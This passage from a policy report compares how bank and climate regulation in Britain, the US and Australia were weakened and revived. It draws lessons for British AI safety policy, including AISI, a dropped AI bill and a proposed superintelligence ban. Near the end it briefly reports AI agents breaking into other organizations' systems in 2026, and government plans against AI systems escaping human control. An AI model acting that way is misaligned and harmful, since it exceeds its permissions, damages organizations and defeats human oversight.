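In Britain, the retreat was mainly in how regulators supervised banks. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks from 1998 to 2013, relied heavily on the banks' own managers to control risks. From 2006 it offered cooperative firms a "regulatory dividend" of less intensive supervision. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) received this dividend in 2006 and 2007. The government began rescuing the bank in October 2008 and eventually put in £45.5 billion.

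The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) describes politicians' calls for lighter supervision before the crisis. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The same month, Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business. The FSA's chairman reassured Blair in a letter that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The team for RBS was about the same size. Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, only one of which concerned the soundness of banks.

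The FSA concluded that if its leaders had proposed much tougher rules before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have met complaints that they were harming London's competitiveness. The FSA was explaining its own failure, so it had a reason to share the blame. Nobody can check what would have happened, but the ministers' speeches are on record.

All the politicians it quoted were from the Labour Party, which was in government. The Conservative opposition was not asking for more supervision either. In August 2007 a policy group set up by the party's leader, David Cameron, proposed ending the regulation of mortgage lending. A month later, customers queued outside Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, to withdraw their savings.

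Party politics explains only part of the failure. Regulators around the world had agreed on the capital rules that let RBS borrow so much, and a stricter FSA might well have applied the same ones. Under Basel III, the international standard that replaced them, RBS would have needed core capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets. At the end of 2007 it had about 2% on that measure.

### From the crash to new laws

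The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The table shows how long after that date each main reform came, although Britain's troubles had begun a year earlier with Northern Rock.

| Law | Main change | Became law | Time since Lehman failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking Act 2009, Britain | Permanent powers to take over failing banks | February 2009 | 5 months |
| Dodd-Frank Act, United States | Stricter rules for large banks and a consumer agency | July 2010 | 22 months |
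| Financial Services Act 2012, Britain | New regulators in place of the FSA | December 2012 | 51 months |
| Banking Reform Act 2013, Britain | Ring-fencing of everyday banking | December 2013 | 63 months |

The House of Commons Library (2013) counted the ring-fencing bill as Britain's fifth major law in response to the crisis. A Labour government passed the first three, beginning with an emergency act for Northern Rock. The Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition that took office in 2010 passed the other two. It split the FSA's work between the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which monitors whether banks are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which monitors how firms treat customers.

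Ring-fencing requires a large bank to put its everyday business, such as savings accounts and payments, into a separate company, so that losses in its investment bank cannot easily affect ordinary customers. In March 2013 the ring-fencing bill passed its second reading, the main Commons debate on its principle, without a vote (UK Parliament, *Second reading Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill*, 2013).

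The parties argued over details, but Labour mostly tried to add to the bill. Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013) records that one Liberal Democrat MP in the governing coalition admitted being "very tempted" by two Labour clauses. In November the House of Lords defeated the government by 222 votes to 217 on a Labour amendment about professional standards. Church in Parliament's *Vote* (2013) lists the Archbishop of Canterbury among those who voted for the amendment.

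British politicians fought much harder over who was to blame. In *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury Mark Hoban MP*, the Conservative minister used the FSA's findings to accuse Labour of following a "political dogma". This fits well with Boin, 't Hart and McConnell's distinction between arguments over blame and arguments over policy, because the parties still agreed on stricter rules. The change of government may even have helped, since Conservative ministers could condemn the old system without condemning their own record in office.

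In the United States, the parties divided over the new rules. The House passed the final Dodd-Frank bill by 237 to 192 with three Republican votes, Courthouse News reported. The Senate passed it by 60 to 39, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 208*. Three Republicans voted for the bill, and the only Democrat to vote against it, Russ Feingold, thought it was too weak. Those three Republicans also gave Democratic leaders the votes they needed to end debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate passes sweeping financial overhaul legislation*.

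The politically divided United States passed its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, more than three years before Britain passed ring-fencing. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so they had nearly enough votes to pass the act alone. They also had good reason to hurry. Republicans won the House less than four months after President Obama signed the act, and at Britain's pace it would probably never have passed.

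Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act six months before its own inquiry into the crisis reported. It could move quickly partly because some proposals already existed. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had suggested a consumer agency for financial products in a 2007 article. Britain waited for an independent commission, which recommended ring-fencing in 2011. It then gave banks until January 2019, more than ten years after Lehman failed, to comply in full.

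### How the repairs have lasted

In 2017 House Republicans passed a bill to undo much of Dodd-Frank. No Democrat voted for it, and it died in the Senate. A narrower bill became law in May 2018. It raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Senate passed it 67 to 31, with support from 17 members of the Democratic caucus, and the House passed it 258 to 159, with support from 33 Democrats. The Democrats' support for Dodd-Frank had protected it from broad repeal, but dozens of them voted to loosen it less than eight years after it passed.

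Silicon Valley Bank, with assets of about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that weaker standards and less assertive supervision after the 2018 law had contributed to the failure. Congress still left the new size limit in place. Depositors got their money back, and the damage was small compared with 2008.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Dodd-Frank created, has faced a more openly partisan attack. Congress had tried to protect it by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. In July 2025 Republicans cut the maximum it can draw from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%. The Trump administration also tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff, and later proposed to dismiss about two-thirds. An appeals court refused to let the second plan start immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals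 court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog staff* (2026). By then the bureau had said it would move all its staff to Washington, which was likely to make many resign.

In September 2026, a third federal judge ruled that the Trump administration's 2025 attempt to halt funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was unlawful (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). That month, Brian Johnson, President Trump's nominee to run the bureau, cleared a Senate committee on a party-line vote (Williams 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). Democratic opposition had dominated his hearing in July. Some of the bureau's work may continue elsewhere. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak 2026) describes states expanding their own enforcement.

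Britain has loosened its rules with much less conflict. Before the crisis, the law required the Financial Services Authority (FSA) to consider the competitiveness of British finance. The Financial Services Act 2012 removed that requirement, but in 2023 a Conservative government gave the new regulators a secondary objective of supporting growth and international competitiveness, which is a stronger duty than the FSA had. Labour kept the objective when it returned to power in 2024 and published a growth and competitiveness strategy for finance the following year.

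Ring-fencing has followed the same course. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) sets out the changes so far. In February 2025 the government raised the threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion of deposits to £35 billion, using secondary legislation, which gets far less scrutiny than a bill. It now wants to let ring-fenced banks do some business that the rules forbid, up to 10% of their risk-weighted lending. The Treasury says this could release up to £80 billion in financing.

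The Conservatives, who led the government that introduced ring-fencing, now want to go further. In July 2026 their spokesperson told the House of Lords that ring-fencing was "no longer fit for purpose", according to Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). Financial Institutions News (2026) reported that peers debated an amendment to repeal it entirely. The main parties therefore disagree about how much to loosen the rules, and neither is asking to tighten them.

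Some of this may be sensible. An independent review in 2022 found that ring-fencing had made large retail banks more resilient but needed updating, because newer rules for handling failed banks do part of the same job. But ministers also sounded reasonable in 2005, and it became clear only after the crash which of the burdens they wanted to remove had been necessary.

### The five questions applied to banks

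Legal power made the largest difference to how quickly reform could begin. The FSA already licensed banks and could demand information from them, so it could reform its supervision without a vote in Parliament. In 2007 it began to reform how it supervised liquidity, meaning whether banks have enough cash to meet sudden withdrawals. In April 2008, months before Lehman failed and years before Parliament replaced the FSA, it launched a program to strengthen supervision generally. These reforms came too late to save RBS.

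Both countries also still had working agencies for supervising banks. The agencies had too few supervisors, who often lacked the right skills, but they could hire more people and give them different instructions. They also already had methods for inspecting banks.

Before the crisis, no large party in Britain championed stricter supervision. Afterward, both main parties wanted it for several years. In the United States, the Democrats came to champion it and Republicans mostly opposed it. Veto points mattered more there because three senators could decide whether the bill passed. A British government with a Commons majority was less likely to have its bill blocked, and its defeat in the Lords pushed it toward a stronger law.

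Repairing regulation took months if measured by emergency powers, two to five years by the main laws, and more than ten by ring-fencing coming fully into force. The crisis was also exceptionally severe, and smaller failures led to much less reform. The first law after Northern Rock dealt narrowly with that emergency, and Silicon Valley Bank's collapse did not lead to a reversal of the 2018 rollback. The case is good evidence that a visible disaster can revive neglected regulation, but only weak evidence that a modest incident will.

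The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is losing capacity, but its founding law remains in force and the Democrats still defend it. A sympathetic president could probably restart much of its work without a new law, although finding experienced staff would take longer. British ring-fencing has the opposite problem, because the Prudential Regulation Authority still has its staff and powers but no main party is pressing for stronger rules.

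The Treasury also wants to move many details of ring-fencing from legislation into the PRA's own rules. That would make ring-fencing less durable, because the PRA could relax it without going back to Parliament. But the PRA could tighten it again just as easily, so the change might improve recoverability if the PRA were willing to use its powers.

### Where banks differ from AI developers

A bank needs permission to operate, and its supervisor can restrict or withdraw that permission. When politicians wanted stricter supervision after 2008, they could begin by instructing supervisors who already had access to the banks' accounts. AISI has no such powers, so a British government that wanted to repair AI safety policy after a disaster would have to start by passing a law, which is slow.

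Even Dodd-Frank's 22 months would be slow for frontier AI. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, abilities that were new on the day of an incident could reach freely available models in a fifth to a third of the time it took to pass such a law.

Governments also had unusual influence over banks in 2008. Many banks needed public money or guarantees to survive, so they could not easily refuse new conditions. An AI developer whose agent causes an accident may need nothing from the government. It may even become more valuable if the accident shows how capable its models are.

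Bank regulators could also share the work across borders. Central banks had been writing common capital standards since the 1980s, and Basel III was a detailed text that most large economies could adopt. The AI institutes' joint guidance on testing is at a much earlier stage, and it is weaker because no developer has to follow it.

One part of financial regulation was closer to AI safety policy because it was voluntary. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act let some investment banks opt into SEC supervision and later withdraw, according to the summary in Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress*. In 2004 the SEC set up another voluntary program, which covered the five largest investment banks. In March 2008, SEC chairman Christopher Cox expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at these firms, days before one of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed. Cox closed the program that September, saying that voluntary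 regulation did not work. By then Lehman had also failed, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and the other two, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

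## Climate policy: division, repeal and a consensus that broke

American parties have fought over climate policy for longer than they have over Dodd-Frank, and Australian parties have fought over it just as bitterly. If polarization at least leaves a policy with a party to defend it, we should see that in these two countries. In Britain, by contrast, nearly every MP backed a climate law in 2008, and the main parties kept to it until 2025.

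### How American voters came apart

Republicans and Democrats responded to climate change in much the same way when it first drew political attention in the United States about 30 years ago, according to *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023). In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought that pollution from human activities was the main cause of rising temperatures. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* puts the figures for March 2026 at 90% and 28%, so the gap grew from 20 points to 62.

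Worry about the climate has also become more partisan. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about it. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and the Republican figure for 2026 was 6%, the lowest yet. Views on policy are about as far apart. The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked this question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

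The consensus may have broken partly because Democratic leaders championed climate action, an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants a party to champion AI safety. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They used automated text analysis to track news coverage over the same years, including messages from each party's politicians. Skepticism, including among Republican voters, moved with those messages, especially the ones from Democrats. The researchers concluded that Republicans had reacted against Democratic leaders' calls for action. An experiment with 3,000 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, provided more direct evidence that party messages cause such a reaction.

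Trends in polls and news can move together for other reasons, and people who take surveys for small payments are not representative of the country. Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, a reply to an essay by the same researchers, puts more weight on worldview, life experience and group identity. These explanations are compatible, since a message from a Democrat can repel only a voter who already identifies with the other side. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) also points out that people rely on party signals most when they find the science hard to judge.

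If Merkley and Stecula are right, campaigning by a policy's champions creates opponents as well as supporters. It isn't obvious what Democrats should have done differently, since they could hardly have campaigned for a climate law without talking about climate change.

### Thirteen years for one law

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. The Senate never voted on it. Republicans won the House the next year, and Democrats did not control the presidency and both houses of Congress again until 2021. In August 2022 they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history.

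Democrats still wanted to pass climate legislation, but their proposal had changed a good deal. The Inflation Reduction Act put no cap on emissions and relied mainly on tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make the equipment. Democrats had too few senators to overcome a filibuster, so they used reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is restricted to taxes and spending. No Republican voted for the act, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a tie in the Senate to pass it.

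The act was a good test of Patashnik's theory that reforms last when they give people investments to defend. More than 70% of the clean manufacturing investment that companies have announced since 2000 is in districts that Republicans now represent, according to *New investments continue as policy changes slow U.S. clean energy manufacturing*, from the environmental advocacy group EDF. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leader not to repeal all the credits.

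Eleven months later, Republicans cut the tax credits. They used the same budget procedure, and the vice president, now JD Vance, again broke a tie in the Senate. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, which also contained most of President Trump's tax program. A member who wanted to save a battery factory's tax credit would have had to vote against the whole package.

The local investments helped protect some of the credits. Congress kept much of the credit for manufacturing, though it ended the credit earlier for wind components and added restrictions on Chinese involvement. But buyers of electric cars lost their credit after September 2025, and wind and solar developers had to start building by 4 July 2026 or begin production by the end of 2027. The airlines Patashnik describes had years to reorganize around deregulation before anyone could seriously have reversed it.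 The clean energy companies had less than three years, and many of their factories were still planned or under construction.

Companies cancelled some of those plans while Congress was still writing the bill. In the second quarter of 2025, they cancelled about $5 billion of clean manufacturing projects and announced $4 billion of new ones. Cancellations had not exceeded new projects in any quarter since tracking began in 2018 (Axios' *Clean-tech cancellations outstripped new investments in Q2* (2025)). In the fourth quarter, cancellations reached a record $8 billion, mostly in the electric vehicle supply chain, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor US Q4 2025*.

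Most of the factories that companies had finished, however, kept operating. The United States had 305 plants making solar, wind, battery and electric vehicle equipment in early 2025 and 418 by the third quarter of 2026 (Clean Investment Monitor, *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026*, 2026). Capacity to make battery cells and solar cells roughly doubled. Companies decided to build most of these plants before the cuts, and fewer new ones are following. In the third quarter of 2026, spending on clean manufacturing fell to $7 billion, its lowest since early 2023, and total clean investment was $59 billion, 22% less than a year earlier (Clean Investment Monitor, *US Q3 2026 Update*, 2026).

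The finance company Crux is more optimistic and expects record clean energy investment of $180 billion in 2026, according to Acharya (2026), *Renewable investments to hit record despite Trump cuts, report says*. The two sets of figures measure different things. Nearly half of the Clean Investment Monitor's total is spending by households and businesses on items such as electric cars, sales of which fell sharply after the credit ended. But spending on large solar and storage projects rose by 3% over the year. Some of that spending is a rush to qualify for credits before they end, so investment in 2026 may be a poor guide to investment in 2028.

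### An attack on the legal foundation

Tax credits come and go with budgets. The Trump administration also went after the power to regulate, which would be much harder to restore.

In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that they endanger public health, and this "endangerment finding" became the basis for limits on vehicle emissions. The finding remained in place throughout President Trump's first term, but on 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded it and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks.

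The legal grounds for the repeal matter more than the repeal itself because they affect how easily a later administration could reverse it. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states that the best reading of the act gives the agency no authority to regulate these emissions from new vehicles. If the courts agree, no future EPA can bring the standards back without a new law from Congress, which would have to clear several additional veto points. If the agency had said only that the evidence was weak, a later president's appointees could have reviewed the evidence and issued a new finding, probably within a couple of years.

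Massachusetts, California and other states asked a court in March to overturn the decision. The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Health and environmental groups, and then a coalition of states and cities, have separately challenged the EPA's partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants. The Environmental Defense Fund estimates that this repeal could add 7.5 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide by 2047.

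The rollback has also created a legal problem for the administration. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies under state law for damage from climate change, and the administration told the Supreme Court that such suits intrude on the EPA's role as the main regulator of greenhouse gases. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) quotes lawyers who said that this argument is weaker when the EPA denies having that role. The administration can still argue that the Constitution reserves interstate and international problems for the federal government. The court heard the case on 5 October but may decide that it came too early. A government that wants to block state action while taking none of its own will face the same problem in other fields.

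State climate laws have held up best where the party that supports them governs the state. California extended its emissions trading system to 2045 in September 2025, and Washington State voters rejected a repeal of theirs by a wide margin in 2024. Pennsylvania, where the parties share power, left a regional trading system in November 2025 as part of a budget deal. Even California needed federal permission to set its own vehicle standards, and Congress revoked that permission in 2025.

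### Australia's two-year carbon price

Both of Australia's main parties went into the 2007 election promising an emissions trading system. Labor won, and by late 2009 it had negotiated a bill with Malcolm Turnbull, leader of the conservative Liberal Party. Turnbull's colleagues then voted 42 to 41 to replace him with Tony Abbott, who opposed the deal. The Senate rejected the bill the next day. The Greens, whose five votes would have been enough to pass it, also voted against it because they thought it was too weak.

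After the 2010 election, Labor needed the Greens and several independents to stay in office. Together they passed a carbon price, which began in July 2012 at A$23 a metric ton and covered about 60% of the country's emissions. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the election that there would be no carbon tax, and Abbott reminded voters of this for three years. He won the 2013 election, and Parliament repealed the carbon price, effective July 2014.

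The carbon price seems to have reduced emissions while it lasted. Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo of the Australian National University compared the main electricity market in the two years the price applied with the two years before, and found that emissions were 8.2% lower. Demand for power was already weakening for other reasons, so they attributed only part of the fall to the price, 11 to 17 million metric tons, or perhaps half of it or somewhat more. Emissions from electricity rose again in the year after repeal.

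Labor had tried to win support for the carbon price by giving households tax cuts and higher pensions to cover their larger bills. Abbott promised that people could keep this compensation after the carbon price was gone, which removed their main reason to defend the policy.

Replacing the carbon tax took nine years. Labor still supported climate policy, but it lost the elections of 2016 and 2019, and by the time it won in 2022 it had ruled out another carbon tax. Instead it tightened the Safeguard Mechanism, a scheme its opponents had created. Since 2016 the scheme had set emission limits for large industrial sites, but the limits were so generous that they restrained hardly any of them. Labor's reform made most of those limits fall by 4.9% a year from July 2023. The scheme covers less than a third of national emissions, so it only partly replaced the tax.

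Labor could move fairly quickly once in office because several institutions had survived. Abbott tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public investment bank, and the Climate Change Authority, which advises on targets, but could not get the bills through the Senate. The authority carried on with few staff until a new climate law in 2022 gave it a formal part in setting targets, which was much faster than founding another body.

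The dispute has not ended. In 2021, a Liberal-led government adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050, meaning that the country would by then remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The Liberals dropped the target in November 2025, after losing two elections in a row.

### Britain's law and the end of agreement

Britain's Climate Change Act passed its final Commons vote in October 2008 by 463 to 3. This was supportive consensus, in which the parties competed to look serious about climate change. David Cameron, the Conservative opposition leader, had called for such a law before the Labour government introduced one.

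The act set a target for 2050, initially an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels. About 12 years in advance, governments must also set carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over five-year periods. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, advises on the budgets and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond to its reports in Parliament. They may reject its advice but must explain why.

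These dates and duties make quiet retreat harder. A government that would rather not discuss the climate still has to propose a carbon budget when one is due. In 2011 the Treasury resisted the committee's advice on the limit for 2023 to 2027. Ministers accepted the limit on condition that they could review it in 2014, and the review left it unchanged. Outsiders can also use the law to challenge the government in court. Campaigners won rulings in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were inadequate, and ministers had to write new ones.

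The act may also have lasted because it required little of anyone when it passed. It left unpopular decisions, such as how people heat their homes, to later governments, some of which avoided them. In 2015 Conservative ministers effectively stopped new onshore wind farms in England and cancelled a planned standard for zero-carbon homes. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak delayed the ban on new petrol cars by five years. The act survived these reversals because a government can keep a distant target while dropping the measures meant to meet it. Still, Theresa May's Conservative government strengthened the 2050 target to net zero in 2019, and by 2024 British emissions had fallen to about half their 1990 level, helped greatly by the end of coal power.

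On 2 October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the act, arguing that its targets raised energy bills and harmed the economy. The party also had an electoral reason, since Reform UK, which is to its right and rejects net zero, was leading national polls and taking Conservative voters. May called the pledge a catastrophic mistake. The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' group, defended the act as a foundation for investment, much as Patashnik would have predicted.

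The act remained in force in 2026. The Conservatives are in opposition, the next general election need not take place until August 2029, and repeal would then require a bill to pass both houses. Almost four years may therefore pass between the pledge and the earliest date it could take effect. Investors can already allow for the risk of repeal, for example when choosing a site for a wind turbine factory. But Labour and the Liberal Democrats still support the act and know they may have to defend it.

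| Policy | Who passed it | Time before the main cut | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clean energy tax credits | Democrats alone, 2022 | Under 3 years | Ended for electric cars, closing for wind and solar, partly kept for factories |
| US endangerment finding | A federal agency, 2009 | 16 years | Rescinded for vehicles, with a court challenge pending |
| Australia's carbon price | Labor, Greens and independents, 2011 | 2 years in operation | Replaced in 2023 by narrower limits on large industrial sites |
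| Britain's Climate Change Act | Nearly all MPs, 2008 | No repeal in 18 years | In force, though the Conservatives promise to repeal it |

The law with the broadest support lasted longest, the reverse of what Maltzman and Shipan found for American statutes. The British act may be an exception because it is mostly a procedure. Parliament had postponed the argument over who pays, so there was no delicate bargain to reopen. A shift of opinion inside one party was also not enough to threaten the act, whereas a single vote in a leadership contest turned Australia's Liberals against emissions trading.

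### Whether extreme weather changed minds

Droughts, fires and floods are frequent possible focusing events for climate policy, and they do affect opinion a little. Gallup found that solid majorities of Americans reported an unusually warm winter in 2012, 2016 and 2017, and that in each of those years the share who worried a great deal about the climate was at least five points higher than the year before. But many people interpret the weather according to what they already believe, and Republican worry reached its record low in 2026, after many more disasters.

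Few, if any, American disasters have produced a climate law. After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in 2012, Congress approved about $50 billion, chiefly for relief and rebuilding. Birkland found that Congress had usually responded to hurricanes this way. In January 2025, wildfires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles. That month President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, and six months later Congress cut the clean energy credits.

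Australia's fires of 2019 and 2020 were a stronger test. They burned more than 24 million hectares and killed 33 people directly, and smoke covered Sydney for weeks. Prime Minister Scott Morrison, a Liberal, set up an inquiry into how the country prepares for disasters but did not change the 2030 emissions target. The fires may have had an effect later. Morrison accepted net zero in 2021, and in the 2022 election that put Labor in power, independents who campaigned on the climate took six seats from the Liberals. Morrison's defeat had many other causes, including the pandemic and his own unpopularity. If the fires did open a policy window, they did so by helping to change the government more than two years later, and the governing party never did what its opponents wanted.

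### What carries over to AI

American voters are much less divided over AI than over climate change. Opinion on AI looks more like opinion on climate change in 2001, when a majority of Republicans still accepted that people were warming the planet. The partisan gap on climate took about two decades to reach its present size. The gap on AI could grow faster, because voters now sort themselves by party more readily than they did in 2001. But politicians still have a chance to avoid a permanent division.

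AI incidents may also be more likely than climate disasters to lead to a decision. Nobody can trace a particular fire to one company's emissions, and a country that cuts its own emissions still suffers from everyone else's. An AI incident usually has an identifiable developer, so a hostile party would find it harder to call it an act of nature.

Delays this long would be much more worrying for AI. Democrats waited 13 years after the House passed its emissions cap to get a climate law, and Labor took nine to replace the carbon price. The delay did lasting damage in both countries because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but the laws still dealt with the same gas. An AI law that passed nine years late would have to deal with a technology its drafters had never seen.

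Climate policy also had help during those years that AI safety is unlikely to get. Solar panels and batteries became so cheap that companies kept buying them under governments that disliked them, since a solar farm earns money whoever is president. Acharya reports that data centers' demand for power is now adding to the orders. An AI developer that delays a model for another month of safety tests, by contrast, usually loses money, and its competitors gain.

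## Britain: AI safety set aside by both main parties, then revived

Britain's main parties agreed on climate policy for 17 years, but their shared enthusiasm for AI safety lasted little more than a year and faded without any dispute between them. Since September 2026 the government has been taking up AI safety again, so Britain is also an early test of how fast a country can reverse a retreat by consensus.

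### How the promised law disappeared

In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, gave a new taskforce £100 million to work on frontier AI. That November he hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks. He also turned the taskforce into AISI. But he said Britain would not rush to regulate, so the institute began without a basis in law.

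Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government's first King's Speech, which sets out the laws ministers plan to introduce, mentioned the idea but named no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would follow within a year, making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and giving AISI more independence from ministers.

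Instead, ministers kept postponing the bill. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Three days later Kyle gave AISI its present name and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers delayed the bill until the summer, reportedly because they did not want to get ahead of the Trump administration. In June they delayed it by at least another year so that it could also cover copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026 included a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let companies try out new products under special supervision.

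In a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper asked why Labour had dropped its promise. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended the new policy by answering that existing regulators understand their own sectors best, but she did not say what had changed since 2024.

The Conservatives did not ask for the missing bill either. Harper opposed a single AI regulator and wanted only a short law giving existing regulators principles to follow. In July the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned that overregulation could stop AI companies from coming to Britain (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). "The cat's out of the bag," she said. "We can't control it."

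Both parties had given up on legislation, but in the June debate Harper and Lloyd both praised AISI, which had by then tested more than 30 models. Lloyd said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings, and she promised to keep funding it.

### Advocates without a party

Some MPs and peers still pressed for a law in these years. In November 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create a central AI authority. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when the general election was called, and he introduced it again the following year. In December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers from several parties backed a call, organized by the campaign group ControlAI, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defense secretary, and Jonathan Berry, who had been an AI minister under Sunak.

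A hundred parliamentarians are about 7% of the two Houses. Many of the supporters were peers, who never face an election, and signing a statement carries little political risk. None of them had to defy a party whip or give up something else they wanted. Because they came from several parties, ministers could not dismiss them as partisan, but for the same reason no party leader had much to gain from backing them. Britain therefore had plenty of advocates and at least one draft law, but no backer who could bring a bill to a vote and win it.

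Judging by the Commons timetable, they had little influence. The first debate in the main chamber on regulating advanced AI was scheduled for 19 November 2026, more than three years after the Bletchley summit (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). It was a backbench debate led by Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, a Welsh nationalist party with only a few seats.

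Still, because of the campaign, ControlAI already had a list of sympathetic politicians when AI agents began breaking into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026.

### September: more money, but no bill

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer. On 7 September his minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament the government's first full response to the incidents. Narayan announced £115 million for two programs, one on AI and biological threats and the other to prepare the government for incidents involving AI agents. He also said ministers would consider whether to expand the coverage of autonomous systems in cybersecurity codes and guidance, but he did not promise an AI bill.

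Others wanted much more. Kelly (2026) reported the same day, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law.

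Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill's second reading was set for Friday 13 November. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support, because a single MP's objection can often stop them.

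The government's reasons were not very convincing. At Labour's conference in late September, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centers to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. A British ban would also not stop a company from building superintelligence in California.

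Burnham was already more ambitious, at least abroad. At the same conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. But on 1 October a PoliticsHome headline still read *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (PoliticsHome, 2026). Narayan wanted a middle way between doomerism and "boomerism".

### October: a promise and a clause

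Eleven days later, on 12 October, Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech at Imperial College London. The promise was weaker than it sounded, since ministers would decide what was necessary, but it was a change from two weeks earlier, when he had been explaining why a law was not needed.

Narayan compared AI with the early factories to argue that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The comparison also weakens his argument, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas AISI's experts need a developer's permission to examine a model.

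Most of the measures that came with the speech were plans to study what could be done. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would explore ways to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control. It would also study how to identify and report near misses. The most practical measure was to expand two pilot projects in which frontier models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems.

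A week later, on 19 October, the government took its first step toward a legal power by tabling an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Ministers had no frontier AI bill ready, but the cybersecurity bill was near the end of its passage through Parliament. Amending a bill that was already available is very close to what the "garbage can" theory of organizations would predict.

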